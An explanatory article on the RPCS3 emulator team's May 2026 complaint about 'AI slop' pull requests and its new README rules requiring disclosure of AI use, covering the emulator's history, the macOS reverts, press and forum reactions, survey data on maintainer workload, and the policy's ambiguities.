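# RPCS3's May 2026 rules on undisclosed AI-generated pull requests

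## RPCS3, its contributors and the events of May 2026

RPCS3 is a free, open-source emulator of the PlayStation 3, the games console Sony launched in 2006. An emulator is a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another, and RPCS3 lets people run PlayStation 3 games on Windows, Linux, macOS and FreeBSD. Because it is open source, anyone may read and alter its code and propose changes to the team that maintains it. In May 2026 the team complained publicly about a rise in "AI slop" among these proposals. The team used the term for code that came from a large language model (LLM, an AI system that produces text, including code, in response to instructions) and either did not work or had not been tested or understood by the submitter. The team threatened to ban people who submitted such code without disclosing their use of AI. Within days it added an "AI Use" section to its README,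 the document on the front page of the project's code repository.

### The emulator and the Cell processor

Two programmers known as DH and Hykem started RPCS3 in May 2011, and the first public release followed in June 2012. According to RPCS3's history page, the earliest versions ran hardware tests and small homebrew programs, which are written by hobbyists. Both founders left in 2016. The code is mostly C++ and is now hosted on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects store their code and discuss changes. Its licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, lets anyone reuse the code as long as they give others the same freedom.

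The team keeps a public list of how well each game runs and counts a game as "playable" if a person can finish it without serious faults. Kotaku (2026) put the playable share of the console's library at 70% in May 2026. TechSpot's *The PS3 emulator that shouldn't exist* (2026) put it at 75% in July, and Yarwood's *80% of All PS3 Games Now 'Playable' on PC* (2026) put it at 80% in October.

The console is hard to emulate in large part because of its processor, the Cell, which Sony, IBM and Toshiba designed jointly. Recalbox's *RPCS3* (2026) describes a main PowerPC core and up to seven specialised processing units, the SPUs. The cores of an ordinary desktop processor share one memory, but the SPUs have their own instruction set, and each can work directly only on its own 256 kilobytes of memory. A game therefore has to copy each batch of data in, let the SPU process it, and copy the result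 out. Studios spread the work of a single frame over all of these units at once and tuned their code to the speed of the real chips.

An emulator has to translate the instructions of both kinds of core into the PC's own instructions, fast enough to run the game at its normal speed. It also has to keep the copying and the signals between cores in the right order, even though the PC's cores run at different speeds. A mistake in translation gives wrong results, perhaps only for one rare instruction. If the order is wrong, a game may freeze on only one make of processor, and only occasionally.

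RPCS3 does the translation with recompilers, which turn blocks of Cell code into PC code using LLVM, a compiler toolkit unrelated to language models. Good work on this part can bring large gains. Tom's Hardware's *RPCS3 PS3 emulator gets Cell CPU breakthrough* credits one developer, elad335, with SPU optimisations in June 2024 that raised performance by 30% to 100% on four-core machines. Much of the console's system software has no public documentation, so the developers have had to reverse engineer it, working out its behaviour by studying the finished product. One contributor gave the team a PlayStation 3 development kit, a version of the console for game studios, which made debugging much easier.

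### How a change gets in, and out again

People outside the team propose code changes to RPCS3 through pull requests (PRs), which someone with authority over the code must accept or reject. The contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request on GitHub, with a title, a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

Pull requests first go through automated checks, which try to build the emulator for various operating systems and run unit tests, small programs that each check one function. According to older RPCS3 release notes, the developer Megamouse added the unit tests and set them to run on pull requests. Such tests can catch a broken text-formatting function, but somebody has to play a game to confirm that it still runs to its final scene.

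A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes into the project, then reviews the pull request. The maintainer reads the comparison, asks questions, and may request corrections or call for help. In the spring of 2026, for example, the graphics developer kd-11 began the title of one pull request with "TESTERS NEEDED". If satisfied, the maintainer merges the pull request, which means accepting its changes into the project's shared code.

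Merged changes reach users quickly. In its release notes for version 0.0.41, RPCS3 tells users always to download the latest build and describes the numbered versions as landmarks, not stable releases. Many larger projects hold merged changes back for weeks while testers look for faults. RPCS3 does not, so its users are often the first to run a change on the full range of games and machines.

Pull request 18423 aimed to fix a race condition on Apple's newer, ARM-based computers. A race condition is a fault in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and the outcome depends on which uses it first. The pull request had waited a while to be merged. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order in which people open them, and those merged just before and after this one mostly have numbers about 200 higher. Retro Replay's *RPCS3 Git Update (April 25, 2026)* (2026) lists the fix in the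 build of 25 April 2026. Users reported crashes, and another contributor opened pull request 18656 to undo the change. *RPCS3 Git Update (April 30, 2026)* (dadmin, 2026) lists the revert in the build five days later.

Developers call this kind of fault a regression, which means that something stopped working after a maintainer merged a change. Both the fix and its removal also appear in the list of changes that Guerrero (2026) recorded on 5 May, in *Accepting request 1350921 from Emulators*, for openSUSE, a version of Linux that packages RPCS3 for its users.

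Nothing in the release notes connects pull request 18423 with AI. Programmers wrote faulty patches long before LLMs existed, and reverting them is routine. The notes for version 0.0.41 list more than 230 pull requests merged from March to early June 2026, and four of these are full or partial reverts, according to their titles.

### Who does the work

Those same notes show that a few developers do most of the programming, while many others contribute a single fix. About 40 GitHub accounts had at least one pull request merged, and around half of them appear only once. Three long-standing developers, Megamouse, kd-11 and elad335, opened roughly half of the total, and Megamouse alone opened about a third. The preceding version had a similar profile, with 279 commits (individual recorded changes) from 26 contributors over 61 days, according to a changelog reproduced by Emu-France. The staff page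 says that the team welcomes anyone who wants to improve the code.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone earns money from working on RPCS3. HotHardware, reporting on the dispute over AI code, wrote that nobody who works on the project is paid for it, and TweakTown's *RPCS3 updates its contribution guidelines after AI-generated 'slop' pull requests caused regressions* said the same. But a copy of RPCS3's README from 24 June 2026 still includes an appeal to support "Lead Developers Nekotekina and kd-11" on Patreon, a website through which fans make regular donations.

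The project's own records contradict the press here. Nekotekina, then the lead core developer, opened the Patreon page in January 2017 and had been working on the emulator full time for five months when the team published RPCS3's *Lead Graphics Developer kd-11 Is Joining Nekotekina’s Patreon* (2017). The team's immediate aim in adding kd-11 was to buy hardware for development and testing, but according to the staff page, donations allowed kd-11 to go full time later that year. In its review of 2017, on the same blog page as RPCS3's *Progress Report* (2018), the team counted two full-time paid developers and numerous volunteers.

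It is less clear who is paid in 2026. A copy of the staff page from November 2025 lists Nekotekina among the former developers, but the biography there still describes a project lead who works full time on donors' money, apparently because someone moved the entry without updating it. Elad335 is now lead core developer, and the notes for version 0.0.41 list no pull requests from Nekotekina. Kd-11 remains very active, with about 25 merged pull requests in that version, and the staff page describes the current staff as working full time and part time. None of these sources shows how much anyone earns. Most likely, donors have paid for the time of at least two developers, one of whom has since left, and nearly everyone else works for nothing. "Nobody is paid" is therefore too strong, but it is close to the truth for most of the people who write, test and review the code.

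### The posts and the new README section

On Saturday 9 May 2026, RPCS3 posted on its X account, "Please stop submitting AI slop code pull requests to RPCS3." The project said the team would start banning those who did so without disclosure, and that people could find plenty of material online to learn debugging and coding. According to the staff page, community manager Ani runs the account, though its posts use "we" and are not individually signed.

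Critics replied at once, and the team argued back. PC Gamer's *Popular PlayStation emulator clamps down on AI submissions* has the fullest account of the exchange. The team said the main problem was with the macOS build, where it had to revert several AI-generated changes after serious regressions. It also said it would not ban people who disclosed their use of AI, except in cases of abuse. Kotaku reported that when somebody asked how the team could be sure it was not rejecting code written by humans, the team replied, with an expletive, that nobody could write such stuff by hand. The team told others that RPCS3 had reached maturity, with 70% of games playable, years before LLMs came along.

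The README section appeared a day after the first post, according to Neowin's *RPCS3 says "learn to code" as it bans autonomous AI agents*, which would make it 10 May. It cannot have appeared later than 11 May, because *AI policy for development* (2026), published with that date by the PlayStation Portable emulator PPSSPP, adopts a shortened and slightly more permissive version of the text.

It is not clear who drafted the section. The notes for version 0.0.41 cover the weeks in question, but none of the pull requests they list has a title that mentions the README or AI. A maintainer may well have added the text directly, since people with write access to a repository can usually change it without a pull request. The text could also have been part of a change with an uninformative title, as one change from that spring is titled only "Some fixes". If a maintainer did add it directly, contributors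 had no pull request to comment on before the rules took effect.

Around 11 May the team announced the guidelines in a second, angrier post on X (reproduced in GamingOnLinux, 2026). The team told the "AI bros" who were "seething" on its social media that it was blocking them, and urged them to leave behind something useful to humanity instead of peddling slop.

These blocks on X stop a person from interacting with the project's account there, but a blocked critic can still open a pull request on GitHub. Repository bans are separate, and the team reserved them for the people who submit the code. The two measures are easy to confuse because the team announced one and threatened the other within about two days, in much the same tone.

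The README section is four paragraphs long and comes at the end of the advice to contributors, after the links to the pages on coding style and developer information. The first paragraph permits AI tools for research and reverse engineering, expects contributors to own and understand whatever they submit, and requires that a human handle communication with the team. The second is a complaint about untested AI-generated code, with a warning that repeated violations will lead to a ban. The third requires disclosure for pull requests opened by AI agents or automated tools. An AI agent is an LLM-based program that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing code and then submitting it. The last paragraph invites anyone who is unsure of their work to talk to the team first, in a GitHub discussion or on the chat service Discord.

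The wording then did not change for at least six weeks. Copies of RPCS3's README from 16 and 24 June both match the text GamingOnLinux printed in May. In the June copy that preserves the original formatting, only the words requiring a disclosure in the pull request description are in bold within the "AI Use" section.

### How people took it

Nearly all the gaming press sided with the team. Kotaku found its rude replies "definitely justified". HotHardware called the rules a sensible choice and hoped others in the industry would follow. On 14 May, Noorali (2026) wrote in *PS3 emulator RPCS3's team is asking AI vibe coders to 'stop peddling'* that the message was brutal but honest. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kotaku, PC Gamer, HotHardware and Neowin all worked from the team's posts and its README, and none quoted a contributor whose pull request the team had turned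 down. Their coverage described the team's view of the submissions in detail but included almost nothing about what the submitters had been trying to do.

Several headlines also made the rules sound like a ban on AI. Neowin's said RPCS3 was banning "autonomous AI agents" from the project, but the README sets out what a pull request from an AI agent must contain, which suggests that agents are not forbidden outright. A later summary line at Neowin was more accurate, describing a ban on the undisclosed use of AI. The headline of a second PC Gamer article, *'Please stop submitting AI slop code'*, went on to say that the team had called time on vibe coding, which means having an LLM write code from plain-language requests, often without reading the result closely. Time Extension's *Learn How To Code* likewise presented the update as a response to a flood of "vibe coded" pull requests, but it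 printed nearly all of the rules, so anyone who read past the headline could see what they allowed. The articles were mostly more careful than their headlines. GamingOnLinux reported that the team was not actually against AI code, and TweakTown read the guidelines as a request for respect and understanding, not an attack on AI as a tool.

Objections came mainly from people who use AI to program. Neowin describes a backlash from AI influencers and vibe coders on X, but the arguments are set out more clearly on discussion sites. One commenter on Hacker News laid part of the blame on projects that give AI agents no guidance. A repository can include a file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that coding agents read before they start work. It could specify that the tests must pass, that new code needs its own tests, and what standard of quality the project expects. Without such a file, the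 commenter argued, people who want to help cannot, because they do not understand what is going on. The suggestion is easy to try and might well improve what the agents produce. But it does not address the team's main complaint, because instructions to an agent do not help the person submitting the code understand it, or get anyone to play the games.

A longer argument ran under Slashdot's *PlayStation3 Emulator Devs Politely Ask Contributors to Stop Submitting 'AI Slop'* (2026). An early commenter observed that the team had objected to slop, not to AI code, and would presumably accept high-quality AI code. Another thought this reasonable, because the origin of good code should not matter. A third answered that anyone able to tell good output from bad hardly needs an LLM, and someone asked whether programmers should then give up compilers too. The more substantial reply was that someone has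 to maintain merged code and answer questions about it, so code that nobody understands remains a liability even when it works.

Some of the support on Slashdot came from people who rely on AI themselves. One programmer who uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at work reported having to check practically everything it produced, but still found it worthwhile because it got a first version out in days instead of months. The programmer sympathized with the maintainers, who receive unchecked code from people who don't intend to maintain it. Another commenter suggested that fans send such code because they want their name on a project they love and sincerely believe they can finally be useful to it.

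In the comments on the GamingOnLinux article, one reader proposed a three-strikes rule across all open-source projects, with a warning for the first piece of slop, a red flag for the second, and a ban from opening pull requests anywhere for the third. Another replied that shared blacklists had a long record of shutting out serious developers, because one hostile maintainer could get a person excluded everywhere just by alleging that they had used AI.

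## What the team called AI slop, and what it cost

In May 2026, the RPCS3 team used "AI slop" to mean LLM-generated code that its submitter does not understand or has not tested, or that does not work. The team never formally defined the term, but in its first post on X it described slop "that you don't understand and that doesn't work", and in RPCS3's README it complained of "untested and unverified AI-generated slop".

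The "or" is an interpretation, since the post joins lack of understanding and failure with "and". On a strict reading, code that works could never be slop. But the team was describing submissions it had seen rather than writing a strict definition, and in those submissions the faults probably occurred together because each leads to the next. Somebody who cannot follow a change to the SPU recompiler does not know which games it might affect, so they do not know what to test and never find out that a game has stopped working.

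A submitter can test code without understanding it. Suppose a Mac owner asks an AI agent to stop a game from freezing. The agent adds a short delay, the freeze goes away, and the owner plays for an hour without trouble but has no idea why the delay helped. If a race condition caused the freeze, the delay may only have made it less likely, and the game could freeze again on a faster or slower Mac. The team would have good reason to call this code slop, even though the submitter could honestly say that it works.

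A programmer may fully understand a change but have no Mac to test it on. RPCS3's own developers sometimes need other people to test their work, and they ask by putting "TESTERS NEEDED" in the titles of their pull requests. Untested code is much more dangerous when its submitter lets the team assume that someone has already run it.

The team did not count all AI-assisted code as slop. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, it said that programmers who "understand the problem, the solution, and the implementation" could write the same code without AI, and tend to use LLMs for repetitive refactoring. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function in every file that uses it. Such work suits an LLM because the programmer knows in advance that the emulator should behave exactly as it did before, whereas someone asking an LLM why a game crashes doesn't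 know what the answer should be.

According to the reply, the team also thinks a submitter should understand the problem, the solution and the implementation. For the freezing game, that would mean knowing which parts of the emulator collide, why a delay, a lock or a different order of operations prevents the collision, and what each changed line does. The Mac owner in the example knows only that the picture stops and that the patch appears to fix it.

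Some critics called the team hypocritical. Techopedia quotes a comment claiming that the developers use AI too but "just hide it better because you actually have real coding experience". The quoted comment includes no evidence for this. The commenter also concedes most of the team's case by crediting the developers with experience, which the team says the slop submissions lack. If the developers do hide their own AI use while demanding disclosure from others, critics can fairly object to that, but the objection is separate from the team's complaint about slop.

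### Bad human code and generated pictures

People, including RPCS3's regular developers, also write broken code by hand. openSUSE's changelog for its RPCS3 package includes a change from the months before mid-February 2026 titled "Fix silly copypasta", which evidently repairs a copy-and-paste mistake. Many other entries correct changes made shortly before.

A faulty patch does the same damage whether a person or an LLM wrote it, but slop can be harder to fix. Someone who wrote a patch by hand usually remembers what it was for, can answer a reviewer's questions, and can often repair it. With slop, the submitter never knew what the code was supposed to do, so the team may have to work that out from scratch.

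The other difference is volume. Writing even a bad patch for a PlayStation 3 emulator used to require some C++, some knowledge of the console and a lot of patience, which kept out nearly everyone who would not have understood their own code. LLMs removed that barrier, so people can now submit patches they could not have written themselves.

Maintainers may not be able to tell generated code from handwritten code by reading it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, write that generated code is "virtually impossible to distinguish from manually written code", so they studied projects whose developers had said they used such tools. The RPCS3 team was more confident, replying that nobody could write such stuff by hand, according to Kotaku. Both may be right if the team had the worst examples in mind. But the team also said that some of the slop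 had passed review, so that code must have looked acceptable to an experienced reader at the time.

The team used the word "slop" again in September 2026, this time for AI-altered graphics. Players had added DLSS 5 to their own copies of the emulator. DLSS 5 is an Nvidia technology that uses AI to make a game's picture look more realistic. According to *DLSS 5 on RPCS3* (Murtaza, 2026), the team disliked the resulting visual "slop". It accused the games industry of using upscalers and frame generation to "hallucinate games" and hide poor optimisation. An upscaler enlarges a low-resolution picture, and frame generation inserts invented pictures between the real ones.

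This complaint was about accuracy. The team told one user that it aimed to reproduce the console as exactly as possible, "optimising down to the CPU cycle level", and a picture repainted by an AI model is no longer the one the PlayStation 3 would have drawn. The team does accept some upscaling. Murtaza notes that RPCS3 already offers AMD's FSR1, which works on one frame at a time, whereas DLSS also uses earlier frames. Tagliaferri (2026), in *L'emulatore PS3 RPCS3 rifiuta DLSS 5*, reports that the team said it does not ship this kind of rubbish, and interprets the remark more as a stance on such techniques than as a technical assessment of DLSS 5.

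The players in that episode were changing their own copies, which an open-source licence allows. Nobody had sent the team code without understanding it, and the README rules apply only to people who want their changes in the shared code. The September remark shows that the team dislikes generated images, but the remark did not widen the definition of slop for pull requests.

### The trouble with the macOS build

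The damage the team described mostly affected the macOS build. According to PC Gamer, the team told its critics on X that AI-generated pull requests were increasing, particularly for macOS, and that only one team member used that system. The same person did most of the testing on Apple computers. A second PC Gamer article reported that most of the AI submissions were for macOS and that only one developer on the main team had the necessary hardware.

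A change that is harmless on most PCs can still cause trouble on a Mac, because Apple's newer computers have ARM processors and most PCs have x86 processors. The two differ in their instructions, their timers and the order in which one core sees another's changes to memory. Such differences can go unnoticed, as an entry in openSUSE's list shows. Parts of RPCS3 pause briefly by counting the ticks of a hardware timer, and the original code assumed an x86 chip running at roughly 3 gigahertz. On most ARM machines the timer ticks at less than 100 megahertz, so every pause lasted far too long.

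The developer who found this noticed that calls to the pausing function were at the top of the list in a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Scaling the pauses to the timer raised *Metal Gear Rising* from 27 to 37 frames per second on the developer's Snapdragon device, and almost all games gain performance on ARM, according to the entry. The entry includes the cause, the fix, the measurement and the hardware, so a reviewer with a similar device could check all of it. A submitter with only an LLM's explanation and no ARM computer can supply the cause and the fix but not the measurement.

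The team doesn't identify a slop pull request in its quoted posts or the README. The closest match in the changelogs is a pair of changes for Apple's ARM computers. One was the race-condition fix in pull request 18423, which was reverted after only five days in late April. The other removed some "ifdef" blocks (code that the compiler includes only for certain platforms) as redundant. According to the lists from Retro Replay and dadmin, it was added and reverted in the same two builds as the fix. The team first complained on X nine days after the build with the reverts.

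The platform, timing and outcome all fit what the team described, but neither list includes the reason for the reverts or how the code was written. A careful programmer working by hand can also wrongly judge a block redundant. Calling these two changes slop would be a guess about the person who submitted them that nothing in the public record confirms.

Reverts are too common to serve as proof on their own, as one would expect in a project that tries out changes in public. In the months covered by openSUSE's list, the developers updated SDL, a library that handles input from devices such as game controllers, reverted the update, and later reapplied it. They made a larger block size the default for translating SPU code, then changed it back. They also merged a fix to the placement of some data in memory and reverted it almost immediately.

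The team has not published a count either. It wrote in the README of "a rise" in slop, and said on X that it had to revert "a few slop PRs" that caused big regressions "a few times". Press reports used stronger words, such as TweakTown's "wave" and "barrage", but gave no numbers. The four reverts in the notes for version 0.0.41, less than 2% of the merged pull requests, put a rough limit on one part of the harm, and some of them may have had nothing to do with AI. However, the team may have been thinking of earlier months too, or may have undone some changes under less obvious titles.

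Few faulty changes therefore seem to have got through, even if each was serious for the people it affected. The submissions that the team read, tested and turned away may have been a larger burden, but nobody has published a figure for those.

### Why checking costs more than writing

In the README, the team wrote that slop "wastes maintainer time" and sometimes breaks the emulator for everyone. Whether this is a serious problem or just an annoyance depends on how much effort it takes to produce and check a patch, how many people can do the checking, and what happens to the faults they miss.

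A person can now point an AI agent at a bug report and have a plausible patch within minutes. The team described one abuse of this as people "throwing a lot of random slop at us to see what passes reviews". That only makes sense if each attempt takes almost no effort, since hardly anyone would spend a weekend writing a patch by hand for a small chance that a reviewer overlooks its faults.

Checking a pull request takes longer than opening one because the reviewer has to establish that the code is right, while the submitter only needs code that looks right. The reviewer has to work out what the change does, what else depends on the same code, and which games it might break. Then somebody has to install the build and play. A race condition may cause a crash only once in several hours, so even a long session without a crash is weak evidence that the change is safe.

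Few people can test the macOS build. A new volunteer would need a suitable Mac, copies of the games, and enough experience with the emulator to tell a new glitch from an old one. Someone with none of these can still submit code for the build.

Faults that get past both the reviewer and the tester reach users almost at once, because RPCS3 tells everyone to run the latest build. The README's phrase "for all users" is a little broad, since a fault that occurs only on ARM Macs does not affect Windows players. But there is no later round of testing to catch such a fault, so the owners of those Macs find it themselves. The team then has to trace the fault, revert the change and check that the revert has not broken anything else.

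A hypothetical example shows how slop can delay good contributors. Suppose a tester has time for 10 submissions a week. In an ordinary week 8 arrive, all of them sound, and the tester gets through them all. Then 8 pieces of slop start arriving each week as well. The tester cannot tell in advance which submissions are sound, and takes the 16 in random order. On average, only 5 of the 10 the tester reaches are sound, and the other 3 sound submissions have to wait.

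More generally, if *s* sound submissions and *j* pieces of slop arrive and the tester can test only *c* of them, the average number of sound ones tested is *s* × *c* / (*s* + *j*). The first 2 pieces of slop in the example don't take testing time from other contributors, because the tester would otherwise be idle. With 24 pieces of slop, the tester would test an average of only 2.5 of the 8 sound submissions. If untested submissions stay in the queue, 16 arrivals and 10 tests a week leave 60 waiting after ten weeks.

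This result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that slop takes as long to check as anything else. If the tester could recognise and reject it in a tenth of the time, the 8 pieces would use up less than one of the 10 places, and the tester could still test every sound submission. Slop that looks competent therefore wastes more of the tester's time than obvious rubbish, which takes fairly little.

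The example also assumes that the tester takes submissions in random order. A real maintainer would probably test the work of familiar colleagues first. Suppose 5 of the 8 sound submissions come from regulars and 3 from newcomers. After testing the regulars' work, the tester has time for 5 of the remaining 11 submissions, so on average about 1.4 of the newcomers' 3 sound submissions get tested. The average number of sound submissions tested rises from 5 to about 6.4, but all the sound submissions left untested are from newcomers. This is bad for a project that wants new developers, and it gives honest newcomers a reason to want slop kept out.

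### What the Linux Foundation's survey adds

RPCS3 has published no figures on review time, so evidence on these points has to come from other projects. The best recent source is a survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, the foundation's announcement of the results on 20 October 2026, reports that maintainers estimate 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", and 31% on large projects. The software company Red Hat sponsored the study, with support from the technology company Futurewei and two of the foundation's own groups, OpenSSF and LF AI & Data.

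The sample was small. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI*, reports that 234 contributors and maintainers took part and that only 111 of them supplied the slop estimate. The organisers recruited participants through the Linux Foundation's newsletters and social media accounts and through partners, including Red Hat. The survey form invited people whether or not they used AI, which avoids the most obvious bias, but people with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on the questions.

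Nobody counted the pull requests, either. The 25% is maintainers' estimate for their own queues, and if generated code is as hard to recognise as Xiao and colleagues say, maintainers will have missed some and wrongly blamed AI for some bad human work. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, also broadens the category to changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good code from an LLM. The figure is best read as a sign that many maintainers see a lot of slop, and it isn't direct evidence about RPCS3.

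It also suggests a milder problem than in the invented example, where half the queue was slop. If 25% of the queue were slop, the tester with 8 sound submissions and 10 places would still reach 7.5 of them on average, or 6.9 at 31%. A project with spare capacity could manage with that. The macOS build of RPCS3 has one main tester and, by the team's account, more than its share of AI submissions, so its situation may well be closer to the invented example.

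Survey respondents estimated that AI reduces the time they spend writing code by 52% on average, according to Rudra, which supports the team's argument about how long code takes to write. About 60% of contributors said they read every line an LLM writes for them and run full tests before opening a pull request, Zorz reports, and very few admitted to skipping such checks. Somebody who skips them saves far more than 52%. Such people are also less likely to read a Linux Foundation newsletter, so the respondents are probably more careful than the contributors who troubled RPCS3.

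The answers on reviewing fit the argument less well. People who use AI said that it cuts their review time by more than 40%, and three in four maintainers use AI tools to vet contributions, mostly to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Yet Rudra reports that 64% of maintainers on large projects say reviews now take longer. Both can be true if AI shortens the review of each change while the changes themselves become longer, worse or more numerous, and 59% of all maintainers reported a growing volume of contributions.

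A rough calculation shows how maintainers can fall behind even when AI helps both contributors and reviewers. In the same working hours, a contributor who needs 52% less time per change can produce about 2.1 times as many changes, while a reviewer who needs 40% less time can handle about 1.7 times as many. Submissions would then outgrow review capacity by about a quarter. The time savings are people's guesses about their own speed, so the exact ratio means little, but the survey gives some support to the claim that AI has sped up writing code more than reviewing it.

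The gap is probably wider for RPCS3, because the survey's figure covers reviewing in general and testing the emulator depends heavily on playing games. An AI summary can shorten the reading, but it doesn't provide another Mac for testing or the hours of play it may take for a rare crash to appear.

The survey counted projects with more than 50 contributors as large. RPCS3 is near that threshold, with about 40 accounts in the notes for version 0.0.41 but surely more than 50 over its whole history. Large projects can share the extra work among more people, but Zorz points out that they also reported the most slop and the fastest growth in submissions. Their maintainers' main concern was burnout (63%), slightly ahead of the quality of contributions (60%), while quality was the main concern on smaller projects.

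RPCS3 was not late compared with other projects when it wrote its rules in May, as many had none. Of the 119 people who answered a question about policy, 35% said their project formally permits AI contributions and 10% said it bans them. Another 23% said their project was planning a policy, and 32% said it had none and planned none. About a quarter of projects had no way of verifying AI-assisted work.

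### What AI does for good contributors

Bad submissions are only part of AI's effect on open-source work. The same survey found large gains for people who use AI well, and the Linux Foundation reports gains for every type of development task it asked about. The RPCS3 team's remark that capable programmers mostly use LLMs for repetitive refactoring is therefore too narrow a description of open-source work in 2026. The gains are smaller on difficult problems, where 21% of respondents said AI had made the work take longer, and much of the work on a PlayStation 3 emulator is difficult.

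Newcomers may gain the most from AI. In the survey, 71% of maintainers said it makes it easier for new people to start contributing. That could help an emulator with a handful of main developers a good deal, if even a few of those who arrive with an LLM stay long enough to learn the code. But more maintainers said that new contributors now need extra mentoring than said they need less, and the mentors are the same people who review the pull requests.

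Fenlon (2026), in *PS5 emulation has gotten an AI turbocharge. So what now?*, describes AI as having sped up work on emulating the PlayStation 5. The comparison with RPCS3 has limits, because Sony's later consoles are much closer to ordinary computers. Harper, in *PS3 Emulation Hits Big Milestone As RPCS3 Achieves 70% Compatibility*, points out that the PlayStation 4 and 5 use the x86 architecture found in most PCs, so an emulator does not have to translate a processor as strange as the PlayStation 3's Cell. Still, the PlayStation 5 work suggests that AI can help emulator developers, and the RPCS3 team did not claim otherwise. Its README permits AI for research and reverse engineering.

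The experience of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, suggests that slop may be a passing problem. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project was overwhelmed by AI slop in its security reports. By April 2026, according to Zorz, Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was instead getting more and more very good ones, almost all made with the help of AI.

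Better AI models are a likely cause of this reversal, which took about a year, but they may not be the only one. The curl project also closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security faults, and so removed one reason to send in many careless reports. Even accurate reports take time to read, though, and not every project had the same experience. In May, PC Gamer cited a complaint from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that a continuing flood of AI reports had made the Linux security list almost unmanageable.

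The timing makes curl's recovery a doubtful guide for RPCS3. Stenberg described the improvement in April 2026, but the emulator team complained of a rise in slop in May, when its contributors could use the same models. The difference may be that faults in curl are easier for submitters to check. An AI agent can usually run curl on an ordinary computer and show that a fault is real before anyone sends a report. To do the same for an RPCS3 crash on a Mac, the agent would need the Mac, the game and the console's system software, and it might need to play for hours. A pull request also creates more work for a project than a report does, because the team has to maintain the code for years after merging it.

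If AI models keep improving, fewer submissions will fail outright. That would weaken the team's complaint that the code "doesn't work", but not its other complaints. If nobody understands a working patch, the next developer who has to change something nearby will still have to figure it out.

### Whether the playability figures prove anything

The dates do not support the team's reply to critics, quoted by TweakTown, that RPCS3 had "reached maturity with 70% playable games" before LLMs arrived. Harper lists 70.55% compatibility among the emulator's 2025 milestones, and according to TechSpot the figure was still 70% in January 2026. Programmers had been using LLMs to write code for years by then.

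The weaker claim that RPCS3 did not need AI to become a successful emulator is more plausible, and there is good evidence for it. The emulator was well over a decade old in 2025, and its developers had solved many of the hardest problems of the Cell processor before LLMs could have been much help. The team's history does not show whether AI could help with the games that remain.

The share of playable titles then rose quickly. In mid-July 2026, TechSpot found 2,681 of 3,559 titles listed as playable, or 75.33%. Another 22.93% were "ingame", meaning they run but with serious faults or poor performance. Yarwood reported that the playable share had reached 80% by 22 October. If the number of titles stayed the same, that is about 166 more playable games in just over three months. The previous five-point rise took about six months, from January to July.

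The team credited the rise since July to more accurate emulation of the processor, the graphics chip and PS Move, Sony's motion controller. Improvements like these can fix many games at once, because games that use the same feature often fail for the same reason. A burst of progress may therefore reflect work that a few developers began long before May. The figures do not establish that the May rules got rid of the slop and gave the team more time for games.

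The percentage is also a poor measure of the harm the team described, because it covers the whole library, while the regressions were mainly on Macs. A crash that affects only Apple's ARM computers could leave the figure unchanged even if it caused a week of serious problems for their owners and the one tester who handles those machines. Someone could also use the same numbers to credit AI for the rise, since the README permits contributors to use it and nobody has published how much of the summer's work involved it.

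A fair test would compare the months before and after 10 May 2026 on how many AI-generated pull requests arrived for the macOS build, how long sound ones waited for review, and how many merged changes the team had to revert because of slop. The team has not released those figures.

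## Understanding the code and communicating as a human

In the opening paragraph of the "AI Use" section, RPCS3's team permits AI tools "for research and reverse engineering purposes". The team expects contributors to "fully own and understand all code they submit". It also requires that any communication with the team, "including code, code comments, and GitHub comments", come from the human contributor and not from "an AI agent acting autonomously".

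These sentences are hard to follow to the letter. The team doesn't say whether an LLM may write code for the emulator, and it seems to shut out AI agents here but sets conditions for their pull requests two paragraphs later.

### Whether an LLM may write the code

Research could mean asking an LLM how the SPUs copy data, or which file in the emulator handles a particular system call. In reverse engineering, an LLM can explain disassembly, the list of processor instructions that a tool recovers from a finished program. Both uses give the contributor information without adding any code to the emulator. The team left writing code off the list.

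If the list of permitted purposes is complete, contributors may not submit code from an LLM at all. PPSSPP's developers may have read it that way, since they added "coding" to the list in their own policy and called that policy slightly more permissive.

But this strict reading conflicts with almost everything else the team wrote. The team announced the section as "guidelines for submitting AI-generated code" in the post reproduced by GamingOnLinux. In the README, it asks contributors to state "which parts were AI-generated", which would make little sense if no AI-generated code were allowed. The team also told critics "We won't ban if disclosed", except in cases of abuse, according to PC Gamer. And treating the list as complete would rule out repetitive refactoring, the one use of LLMs that the team attributed to competent programmers.

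By contrast, Techopedia paraphrased the permitted purposes more broadly, as research, reverse engineering "or development". That fits the team's replies better, but under that reading the team would have had no reason to name two purposes.

The rules most likely mean that contributors may use AI to find things out, with no special conditions, and that the team tolerates LLM-written code from people who understand it, have tested it and are open about where it came from. HotHardware interpreted them in roughly this way. But a newcomer who reads only the README could easily conclude that the team would reject even a well-understood patch if an LLM had drafted it.

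### What counts as understanding

The team doesn't explain what it means to "fully" understand code. Nobody could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because RPCS3 depends on LLVM, graphics drivers and console software that Sony never documented. Even its main developers revert their own changes. The standard has to depend on the patch, so that someone who corrects a menu label doesn't need to know how the SPUs work.

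As a workable definition, contributors understand a patch if they can explain the fault, explain why the change fixes it, name the change's likely side effects, and repair the code if it later breaks. The first two abilities come almost directly from the team's remark about understanding "the problem, the solution, and the implementation". The other two matter because the team has to maintain the code after merging it.

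Suppose a game's sound crackles and a contributor fixes it by enlarging the audio buffer, which holds sound waiting to be played. The contributor should know that the game sometimes delivers sound late and that a larger buffer covers the gaps. They should also realise that sound will lag further behind the picture in every game that uses the same code, and that this would be worst in a rhythm game. If somebody later complains about lag in *Guitar Hero*, the contributor should know where to look and what they could change without bringing back the crackle.

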